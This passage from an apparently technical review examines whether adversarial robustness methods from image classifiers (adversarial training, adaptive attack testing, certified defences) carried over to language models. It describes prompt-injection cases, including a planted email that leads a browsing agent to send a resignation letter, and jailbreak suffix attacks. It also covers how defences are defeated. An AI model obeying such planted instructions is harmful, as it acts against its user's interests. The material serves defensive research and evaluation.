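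In the hardest case, tree search in the calendar scenario, a warning in the prompt reduced failures far more than training did. It cut Gemini 2.0's failure rate from 100 to 10.8 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 with the same warning failed 6.2 per cent of the time. Combining the two defences was the best option tested, but the warning accounts for most of the improvement. The warning also has a drawback, because it instructs the model not to reveal private information and users sometimes want an assistant to do so, for example when booking a flight.

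Shi's group found that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss in general ability. An early release of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, in line with other leading models. Shi's group present this as a counterexample to the view that adversarial training always makes a model worse, and say it is why Gemini's training mixture included their data.

This doesn't contradict Tsipras's theorem, which concerns an invented task where the inputs an attacker could manipulate were also the best guide to the right answer. Obeying a stranger's instructions in an email is seldom the best way to summarise it, so a model can stop obeying them with little loss of performance. The evidence is fairly thin, though. A chatbot ranking can easily miss small losses, and Shi's group cites several other studies in which adversarial fine-tuning reduced performance slightly.

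### OpenAI's Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle closer to the two loops of 2017. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This model can test an attack in a simulator before choosing it, and can see the agent's full reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see.

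In one example, the attacker sent a user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent.

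OpenAI says it used this training in a released product, but it gave no success rates from before or after, so its account tells us little about how well the training worked. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) similarly acknowledges that no model is completely immune.

### Is this just patching?

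One could object that neither company is doing adversarial training in the 2017 sense. Mądry and colleagues aimed to resist a whole class of attacks, "in contrast to defending only against specific known attacks". Shi's group says that its training protects against known attacks and that any protection against others can't be quantified. It also used the same attack algorithms for training and testing. A critic could fairly call this patching on a large scale.

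Mądry's networks also trained only on attacks found by a particular search, projected gradient descent (PGD), so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The promise of robustness to the whole class of attacks depended on the conjecture that PGD found attacks near the maximum loss. Accuracy dropped another four points when the test attack used twenty steps instead of seven.

The average success rate of attacks on Gemini also fell by 47 points with the calendar tool, which was missing from the training data, and by the same amount with email. Other changes between the two models could explain part of the drop, but Shi's group had seen no comparable improvement in earlier generations, so the training probably caused much of it. Unlike a narrow patch, the training seems to have taught the model something about planted instructions that carries over to other tools, though not enough to stop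 the best attack.

The objection therefore applies to the guarantee but not to the procedure. Because the set $S$ was stated, other researchers could test a defence against exactly the attacks it was supposed to stop, and a failure was unambiguous.

### What carried over

The problem persists in a different form. The evidence from Google and OpenAI concerns prompt injection. Neither company's account describes training against small pixel changes, and Shi's group tested mostly text.

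Adversarial training also carried over in altered form. The evidence for this is of the highest grade, because both companies say they used it in released models. Language models have replaced PGD in the search for attacks, and new attacks are added in rounds instead of at every training step. Latent adversarial training keeps more of the original mathematics, but there is no public evidence that a frontier developer uses it.

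Only some of the earlier findings clearly carried over to language models. Training on weak attacks still gives weak protection. Shi's group warns that models trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks may fail on unseen ones, even in the same scenario. The claim that larger networks are more robust has no clear equivalent in language models, since Gemini became more capable without a similar gain in resistance to attacks. The trade-off with accuracy appears in some experiments on open models but not in Google's account of Gemini, so it can't be treated as a general rule for language models.

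Neither company's account includes an equivalent of accuracy under a fixed $\epsilon$, the old measure of success. Google instead reports success rates for a few named attacks. These figures help track one company's models over time, but they depend on how good the company's own attackers are, and they can't be compared with OpenAI's because there is no shared leaderboard.

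## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Years before Google published its success rates for attacks on Gemini, researchers studying image classifiers learned that a defence can look strong merely because nobody has designed an attack for it. They therefore adopted the rule that whoever tests a defence must know how it works and try to defeat it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. The rule doesn't depend on the type of model, so it can transfer to language models even where the old defences do not.

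### A rule from cryptography

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule to a principle that Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 and that security engineers still follow. The principle is that designers should assume the opponent knows everything about how a system works. Cryptographers, for example, keep the key secret but expect the algorithm to be public.

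A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. New random numbers generated for each input meet this standard. A single random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Ordinary testing cannot replace testing by an attacker who searches for failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure. One successful attack is also enough to refute a defence, whereas its inventor has to show that no attack works.

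### Nine defences re-tested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied the rule to nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits set in each defence's paper.

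An attacker using projected gradient descent follows the slope of the loss to search for images that the network misclassifies. A defence obfuscates the gradient when it makes that slope useless without eliminating those images. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. After a tiny change, a pixel at 0.52 still rounds to 0.5, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Yet an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.031 can move it to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the network is still vulnerable even though the search failed.

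Athalye's group got around such steps by keeping them when computing the network's answer and ignoring them when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

It works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Other defences transformed the image at random, which made each gradient unreliable, so the group averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences ran the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large, so the group rewrote the problem in different variables.

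Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients, and to 5, 9 and 55 per cent for the others. Three of these figures leave out adversarial training that the inventors had proposed adding. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy, in line with their claims.

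The paper also lists symptoms of obfuscated gradients, which suggest that the attack's search is failing rather than that the model is robust. An attack that takes one large step may work better than one that takes many small steps. An attacker without access to the gradient may succeed more often than one who has it. Random guessing may find failures that the gradient search missed. An attack may also fail on some images even when it can change them without limit.

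### The 2019 advice and its limits

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into general advice in "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019). The nine authors, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Tsipras, were a mix of people who had invented defences and people who had broken them. They wanted every defence to come with a precise threat model, because without one no experiment could disprove its claimed robustness. They advised testers to attack the whole defence, tune the attack to it, try several quite different attacks rather than only the one used in training, and release the code and the trained model. They also said that attackers can refute a defence's claim only by breaking it within its stated limits, though breaking it outside them is still useful research.

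One recommendation is that testers pick the most effective attack for each image before averaging the results. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 50 of 100 images. Reporting only the better attack gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. But if the attacks fool the network on different images, an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image, and the accuracy is zero.

The advice includes a long checklist and a warning against relying on it. Some worthless defences would pass every item, and the adversarial training developed by Mądry's group failed some items even though it was among the strongest defences known.

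The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The tools for a better attack already existed, but developers had not used them well. Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence has to be analysed separately.

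Carlini gave a later example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers in around 2024. A defence published at a top security conference correctly classified 92 per cent of ordinary images and nearly 100 per cent of those altered by its authors' own attack. This was an obvious warning sign, because an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

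### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind had the same problem with a production model. Before building new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tried a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing planted instructions, optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools that were absent from the newer model's adversarial fine-tuning. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5.

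Attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 did far better than the fixed set, and the most effective one nearly always worked with the calendar tool. Shi's group writes that it would have overestimated the model's robustness if it had stopped at the fixed set. Some of the gap may be because the fixed set covered more tools and more types of private data.

A better-matched comparison tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, such as paraphrasing the retrieved text or asking another model whether an attack had taken place. Researchers ran three attacks against each defence, optimising them first on the undefended model and then with the defence in place. The second, adaptive version did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence.

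In the other eight it did worse, which shouldn't happen to a competent attacker, who can always go back to the old text. Shi and colleagues suspect something like obfuscated gradients, where the defence makes the feedback too noisy for the search to work but leaves the model vulnerable. A tester therefore needs to run both versions and report the more successful one. Carlini's group had recommended trying attacks built on other models for much the same reason.

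Google's version of adaptive testing is weaker than the old one because its attackers never see the weights. They also adapt by rerunning the same automated search, whereas Tramèr's group wanted a person to study each defence. A highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to create, so a real attacker could afford to search for much longer.

### Adaptive testing elsewhere

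One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on "robustness against adaptive attackers" that covers coding, among other settings. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, the company's tests use an attacking model that makes up to 200 attempts and learns from its failures.

Developers now report how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts, much as image researchers plotted it against the size of the permitted change. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 is 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, the chance within 15 attempts was 16.5 per cent. These are large differences, but 15 is a small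 number of attempts. Google's search needed far more queries to find its best calendar attack, although an attacker could then reuse that one text against many users.

Governments have also taken up the rule. One lesson that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the American standards agency, drew from its experiments on hijacking AI agents is that evaluations need to be adaptive. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents findings from a public contest to devise new attacks, which the center analysed with its British counterpart, several frontier developers and the testing company Gray Swan.

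Such tests are still needed. In October 2025, researchers re-tested twelve recent language-model defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations had put the attack success rate near zero for most of the twelve.

### Are language models too hard to test?

Adaptive testing works best when success is clearly defined, the attacker's options are limited, and the available attacks come close to the worst case. Rando and colleagues argue that work on language models usually lacks all three, because its problems are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. They fear that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

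They point out that it is unclear what counts as an attack. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness. Attackers may also retrain an open model, which is a real threat if the model is supposed to withhold dangerous knowledge. Doing the same to an image classifier would have been pointless, since anybody can train a classifier to be wrong. It is also less clear now what counts as training data. A model can know the plot of *Harry Potter* from Wikipedia without having been trained on the book, which complicates any test of what it was trained on.

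In their view, the problems are harder to solve because defenders can't search automatically for the worst attack when there is no bound on the changes an attacker can make. Besides training on known attacks, developers resort to external filters and random alterations to the prompt, and nobody can state formally how much security any of these provides.

Weak automated judges make defences harder to evaluate. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same cases. Testers also have to check that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe. Usefulness is hard to measure across every possible task.

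Rando's group sets out four opposing views. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real security, which was always going to be harder. The group agrees that pixel limits were a simplification, but thinks scientific work still needs simplified problems. Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because a model must never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. The group replies that an attacker can break a forbidden question into innocent ones, and that detectors which looked promising on images later failed.

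Others hold that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. Many people also point out that new models are harder to attack than old ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this is true of typical attacks, but that robustness in the worst case has barely improved.

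The paper's title claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" is stronger than this argument supports. Even with freshly optimised attacks, the most effective search against Gemini's email tool succeeded little more than half as often on the newer version. This is progress against adaptive attacks, though on a narrow task. Success on that task can be tested exactly, which Rando's group acknowledges is often true of prompt injection. The calendar result fits their pessimism much better, because the same search succeeded almost as often on the newer version as on the older one.

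In his talk, Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, was less certain that language models are harder to defend. Asked about this, he said text might be easier because it offers far fewer possible inputs than an image. He was more worried about evaluation. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, but didn't think anyone knew how to do so for a language model. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial examples first. He also said that studying attackers is useful even when the concern is accidents, because a model that a determined opponent can't make misbehave is unlikely to misbehave by chance.

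Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar diagnosis independently. They write $\delta^*$ for the greatest change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause. Testers can only bracket it:

$$\underline{\delta} \le \delta^* \le \overline{\delta}$$

Testing a defence with an attack gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, and a mathematical proof gives an upper bound. Automated attacks on language models are weak, so the lower bound may be far below the damage that is actually possible.

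One of the old checks for a faulty attack on an image classifier was to remove the limit on how much the attack could change the picture. An attacker with no limit can always succeed by substituting another picture, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, while people still succeed by hand, so this check no longer distinguishes a faulty test from a strong defence.

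Schwinn's group recommends measuring one kind of harm at a time, on open models, with shared leaderboards. A benchmark that combines copyright with toxicity, for instance, penalises a model whose developer never tried to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. Rando and colleagues similarly favour narrow, formal problems for work meant to advance the science. But image robustness was such a problem, and Carlini counts more than nine thousand papers on it and reports very limited progress. Because the problem was well defined, researchers could discover that defences failed, which is valuable, but they didn't produce many that worked.

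### Which parts developers took over

Developers of frontier language models still need to know whether a defence is strong or merely untested. The evidence for this is of the highest grade for Google, which describes facing this question with Gemini 2.5.

The methods carried over with changes. Like earlier image researchers, Google optimises attacks against models with the defence in place, but it searches by querying the model instead of using gradients. There is no public evidence that frontier developers use the specific techniques for getting around obfuscated gradients.

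The finding that tests with fixed attacks overstate robustness carried over unchanged, and the Gemini comparison and the 2025 re-test both support it. Obfuscated gradients may have a counterpart in text, but this is unconfirmed.

The evaluation practice clearly carried over, though in altered form, since Shi and colleagues cite the 2019 and 2020 papers as their reasons for testing adaptively. Evaluators still test with knowledge of the defence, but mostly without full access to the weights, a stated limit on the attacker or release of the trained model. As a result, outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's test of its own frontier model.

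## Certified defences

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input in a stated set. Other methods give weaker assurance, since a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and adversarial training hardens a model only against the attacks that a search produced. By 2018 researchers had seen so many defences broken that some stopped trying to improve tests and looked for proofs instead.

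Accuracy measured under one attack can fall when somebody finds a stronger one. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to a given size alters the label, so no attack within that size can lower it. The definition requires correct labels because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 they worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that an input is safe or give no answer, and they sometimes give no answer for a safe input.

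### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is a conservative method. It computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take over all permitted inputs, one layer at a time. Take an invented network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad s=3h_1-0.5h_2$$

The network outputs "cat" if the score $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. For the input $(0.6, 0.2)$, the score is 0.8. In this example, an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

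- The inputs then lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$ and $[0.1, 0.3]$.
- The first unit lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$ and the second in $[0.6, 1.0]$.
- The score is at least $3\times0.2-0.5\times1.0=0.1$, so the answer is "cat" for every permitted input.

The true minimum is 0.2. The calculation combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, but $x_1$ cannot take both values at once. If the attacker may move each input by 0.12, the computed bound falls to −0.04 while the true minimum is still 0.08, so the method fails to certify a safe input. The gap between the bound and the true minimum builds up from layer to layer.

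Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, reduced the slack by training networks to minimise the interval bound on the loss. No attacker can exceed this bound, whereas projected gradient descent finds only a loss that an attacker can reach. Minimising the bound pushes the network towards weights for which it is tight. The resulting networks had the best verified accuracy of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, and one gave meaningful bounds on a downscaled version of ImageNet.

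### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the network's insides at all. They took an idea that Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed and proved the exact guarantee for it. Add random noise to an image many times, classify every noisy copy with the base classifier $f$, and return the most common label:

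$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the answer of the smoothed classifier $g$ can't change within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is an $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is $0.5\times1.28$, or about 0.64.

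The proof works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. Of all classifiers that assign the top label to 90 per cent of the original cloud, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. With that classifier, a move of 0.5 cuts the top label's share to $\Phi(1.28-1)$, or 61 per cent, which is still a majority, and a move of 0.64 cuts it to 50 per cent. The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever the network's size or design.

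On ImageNet, which no other certified defence could handle at full resolution, Cohen's group reported these results:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. More noise makes larger radii possible but reduces accuracy.

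Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the group classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took a statistical lower bound, which leaves at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure and not to the original network, so a user who wants it has to run the network many times for each image.

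### The trouble with many pixels

Image attackers usually have a limit on how much they can change each pixel value, instead of on the total distance. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts a certificate for total distance into one for each pixel value by dividing the radius by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to each of them, well below the 8/255 that Mądry's group trained for. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers a change of less than half of one brightness level to each.

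Choosing a better noise distribution doesn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a very broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable per-pixel change shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that as $d$ grows, the noise needed for a fixed per-pixel guarantee eventually obscures the image.

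There are two ways to partly avoid these limits. First, Cohen's group pointed out that a larger image stays recognisable under heavier noise, which allows a larger $\sigma$. Second, the limits apply to methods that look only at vote shares, and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that used further information about the classifier to get larger radii. However, according to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), one algorithm that uses such information is 100 times slower.

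### Certified word substitutions

Certified defences for text also existed before 2020. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word of a text with any word from a short list of similar ones, such as "movies" for "films". If 50 words of a review have five alternatives each, there are $6^{50}$ versions, too many to try. The group instead applied interval bounds to the whole range of permitted replacements. This required new interval formulas for multiplication and softmax, which are used in attention layers, the main component of today's language models. Accuracy under these substitutions was 75 per cent, both on film reviews and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

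Interval bounds did not work on deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76 per cent of the film reviews.

All of these systems label text written by somebody else, and the attacker may only adjust the wording. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot, by contrast, writes the entire prompt.

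### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the majority vote to defend against jailbreaks. It mainly targeted an attack that appends a string of odd-looking characters, called a suffix, to a forbidden request. The defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a few per cent of the characters in each, chosen at random. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and the defence returns an answer from the majority.

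The guarantee rests on an assumption that the paper calls *k-unstable*: the attack works if fewer than $k$ characters of the suffix change, and fails whenever $k$ or more do. Given that, one can calculate the chance $\alpha$ that a single altered copy defeats the attack. The chance that the whole defence succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this comes to 99.4 per cent for a hypothetical $\alpha$ of 0.8 and 37 per cent for 0.4. Voting therefore helps only if most copies would defeat the attack on their own.

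This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images. Cohen's theorem applies to any classifier and every change within the radius. Robey's applies only to suffixes that fail when enough of their characters are changed, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that survives those changes. The paper's own measurements fit the assumption only roughly, since changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could bring the success rate below 1 per cent, but not to zero.

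In practice, the defence worked well against the attacks it was built for. Without it, the suffix attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama 2, both open models. With more than six copies, the success rate fell below 1 per cent on both. The success rate of an attack written in ordinary prose only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. An adaptive attack did no better than the non-adaptive version, which might mean that the defence is strong or that the adaptive attack, built on a stand-in for the real system, was weak.

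Every prompt requires $N$ queries, usually 20 or fewer. Altered prompts are also harder for the model to understand. Changing 5 per cent of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. For this reason, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning instead of random character changes.

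Robey and colleagues say they modelled their defence on randomized smoothing, which came from image research. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), starts with image classifiers and ends with jailbreaks. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, sat on the thesis committee.

### Repairing the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As more characters changed, attacks succeeded less and less often, but the rate decayed smoothly and never reached zero. For the suffix attack on Llama 2, they fitted

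$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

On this curve, about 1.3 per cent of attempts still succeed no matter how many characters change. The authors therefore assume only that an attack with at least $k$ altered characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 5 per cent gives $k=6$, and they find that ten queries are typically enough for a 95 per cent chance of stopping the attack.

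The new assumption is more believable, but $\varepsilon$ comes from the attacks run in the paper, and the threat model leaves out an attacker who adapts to the random changes. The paper acknowledges that the curve may not hold for other attacks or models. Such a figure is closer to a careful test result than to a certificate, because it predicts how well the defence will do against more attacks of the same kind.

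Two papers from 2026 return to a stated set of inputs, in which the attacker may replace up to $r$ tokens or words and nothing is assumed about how. They hide part of the prompt at random, many times over, and take a vote. Whenever the hidden part happens to include all the replaced tokens, the model sees just what it would have seen without the attack. If $s$ of $n$ tokens stay visible, this happens with probability

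$$\rho=\binom{n-r}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

The attacker can take at most $1-\rho$ from the leading answer's share of the vote and give the same amount to the runner-up, so a certificate requires

$$p_A-p_B>2(1-\rho)$$

If a prompt has 100 tokens and 10 stay visible, certifying against one replaced token requires a lead of 0.2 in the vote, and certifying against six requires 0.96. Seven would require a lead above 1, which is more than even a unanimous vote gives. The defence can therefore certify against at most six replacements, and only if the model can judge a prompt from a tenth of its text.

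Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim far more than this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on partly hidden prompts and report a median certified radius of eight tokens with 70 per cent of the text visible. But their theorem gives the required lead as $1-2\rho$, while their proof gives $2-2\rho$. With 70 per cent visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single replaced token, so the required lead is 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the proof certifies nothing at that setting. The reported drop in successful suffix attacks, from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is a test result rather than a guarantee. The certification runs used 100,000 samples, and the full set took about 450 GPU-hours.

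*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the right condition but multiplies its right-hand side by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1. A smaller factor gives a larger certified radius, so the certificate's reliability depends on how well the chosen value is justified. To save computation, a language model reduces the text to its most informative words, and synonyms from a dictionary replace the hidden words. The radius counts changes to the shortened text. An edit to the full text might change which words the model keeps, and the certificate doesn't cover that.

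### The case against transfer

The argument that certificates can't transfer to frontier models is that a certificate needs a bounded set of inputs, an exact property of the output, and a feasible amount of computation, and that frontier models meet none of these requirements.

The need for an exact output property is the smallest obstacle. A model can phrase the same refusal in countless ways, so voting would be pointless if each text counted as a separate label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model as a judge to sort the answers into "harmful" and "harmless", which turns the problem back into classification. The theory allows for a judge that errs at a fixed rate below one half, but assuming a fixed rate is optimistic because a real attacker would look for answers that fool the judge. Some failures don't require a judge,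 since a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent a passport number to a stranger.

Computation is a bigger obstacle, though a shrinking one. Seferis's group calculates that certificates can be computed with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual, with little loss. If an answer costs one cent, this reduces the cost of certification from $1,000 for 100,000 samples to between $1 and $10. That is still far too expensive for ordinary chat, and worse for an agent that works for an hour, but it may be acceptable for a small classifier that screens prompts. Voting can in principle be used with closed models, because it requires only the ability to send queries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which analyses smoothing defences in general, presents its method as usable with any language model that can be queried.

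The assumption that an attacker can make only bounded changes holds up better for images than for text. Seferis's certificate covers small changes to an image while the text of the prompt stays fixed, which is a real threat for models that accept images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds certification most natural for the parts of a system that process images, and calls end-to-end certification of instruction-following an open challenge. For text, even with cheaper computing, a guarantee against six replaced tokens offers little protection when the attacker can write a new paragraph.

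The premise depends on the assumption that the guarantee must be about how the model responds to inputs near a given one. A guarantee about what the surrounding software will allow doesn't require defining a set of nearby inputs.

### Guarantees outside the model

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects an agent from prompt injection without relying on its language models to resist the attack. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

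Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents. The plan was written before any model read that email, and it has no forwarding step. The email may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. This guarantee holds for an email of any wording or length, provided the interpreter and its rules are correct. It doesn't cover the content of the summary, which a hostile email could still distort.

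According to the same paper, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to systems of several agents, describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. Some loss is to be expected because an agent often can't know what to do until it has read something.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach in a product. OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post on Atlas that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging", and that an agent may meet hostile text in an effectively unlimited number of places. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a setting that offers a different kind of guarantee by switching off tools an attacker could use to extract private data. Browsing, for example, is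 limited to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

Planted instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode, for instance through a stored page, as OpenAI explains in a passage quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Users also lose features, including agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

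These defences probably do not descend from research on certification, although their aim looks similar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* traces CaMeL to classical software security, where people separated trusted instructions from untrusted data long before anyone certified a neural network. OpenAI's announcement describes blocking network requests, which does not require a theorem about classifiers.

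### How much of certification carried over

Researchers who work on language models still work on proving that no permitted input can change a model's output. Developers want guarantees too, but CaMeL and Lockdown Mode limit what happens after the output has changed. This resembles the older problem but doesn't count as earlier research carrying over.

Randomized smoothing carried over in an altered form that masks tokens or changes characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. The evidence is of the third grade (outside application) and comes mostly from open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Interval bound propagation had already failed on BERT. Google's account of defending Gemini and OpenAI's account of hardening Atlas report no certificate. These two accounts of prompt injection don't show what every developer does, but a certificate would have been worth advertising in them.

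The trade-off between noise and accuracy carried over. SmoothLLM loses accuracy as it changes more characters. In experiments by Cheng's group, Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67.9 to 34.2 per cent as the visible share of the prompt fell from 70 to 10 per cent. The formula for the radius did not carry over to text, because it relies on adding Gaussian noise to the input, which is impossible with words.

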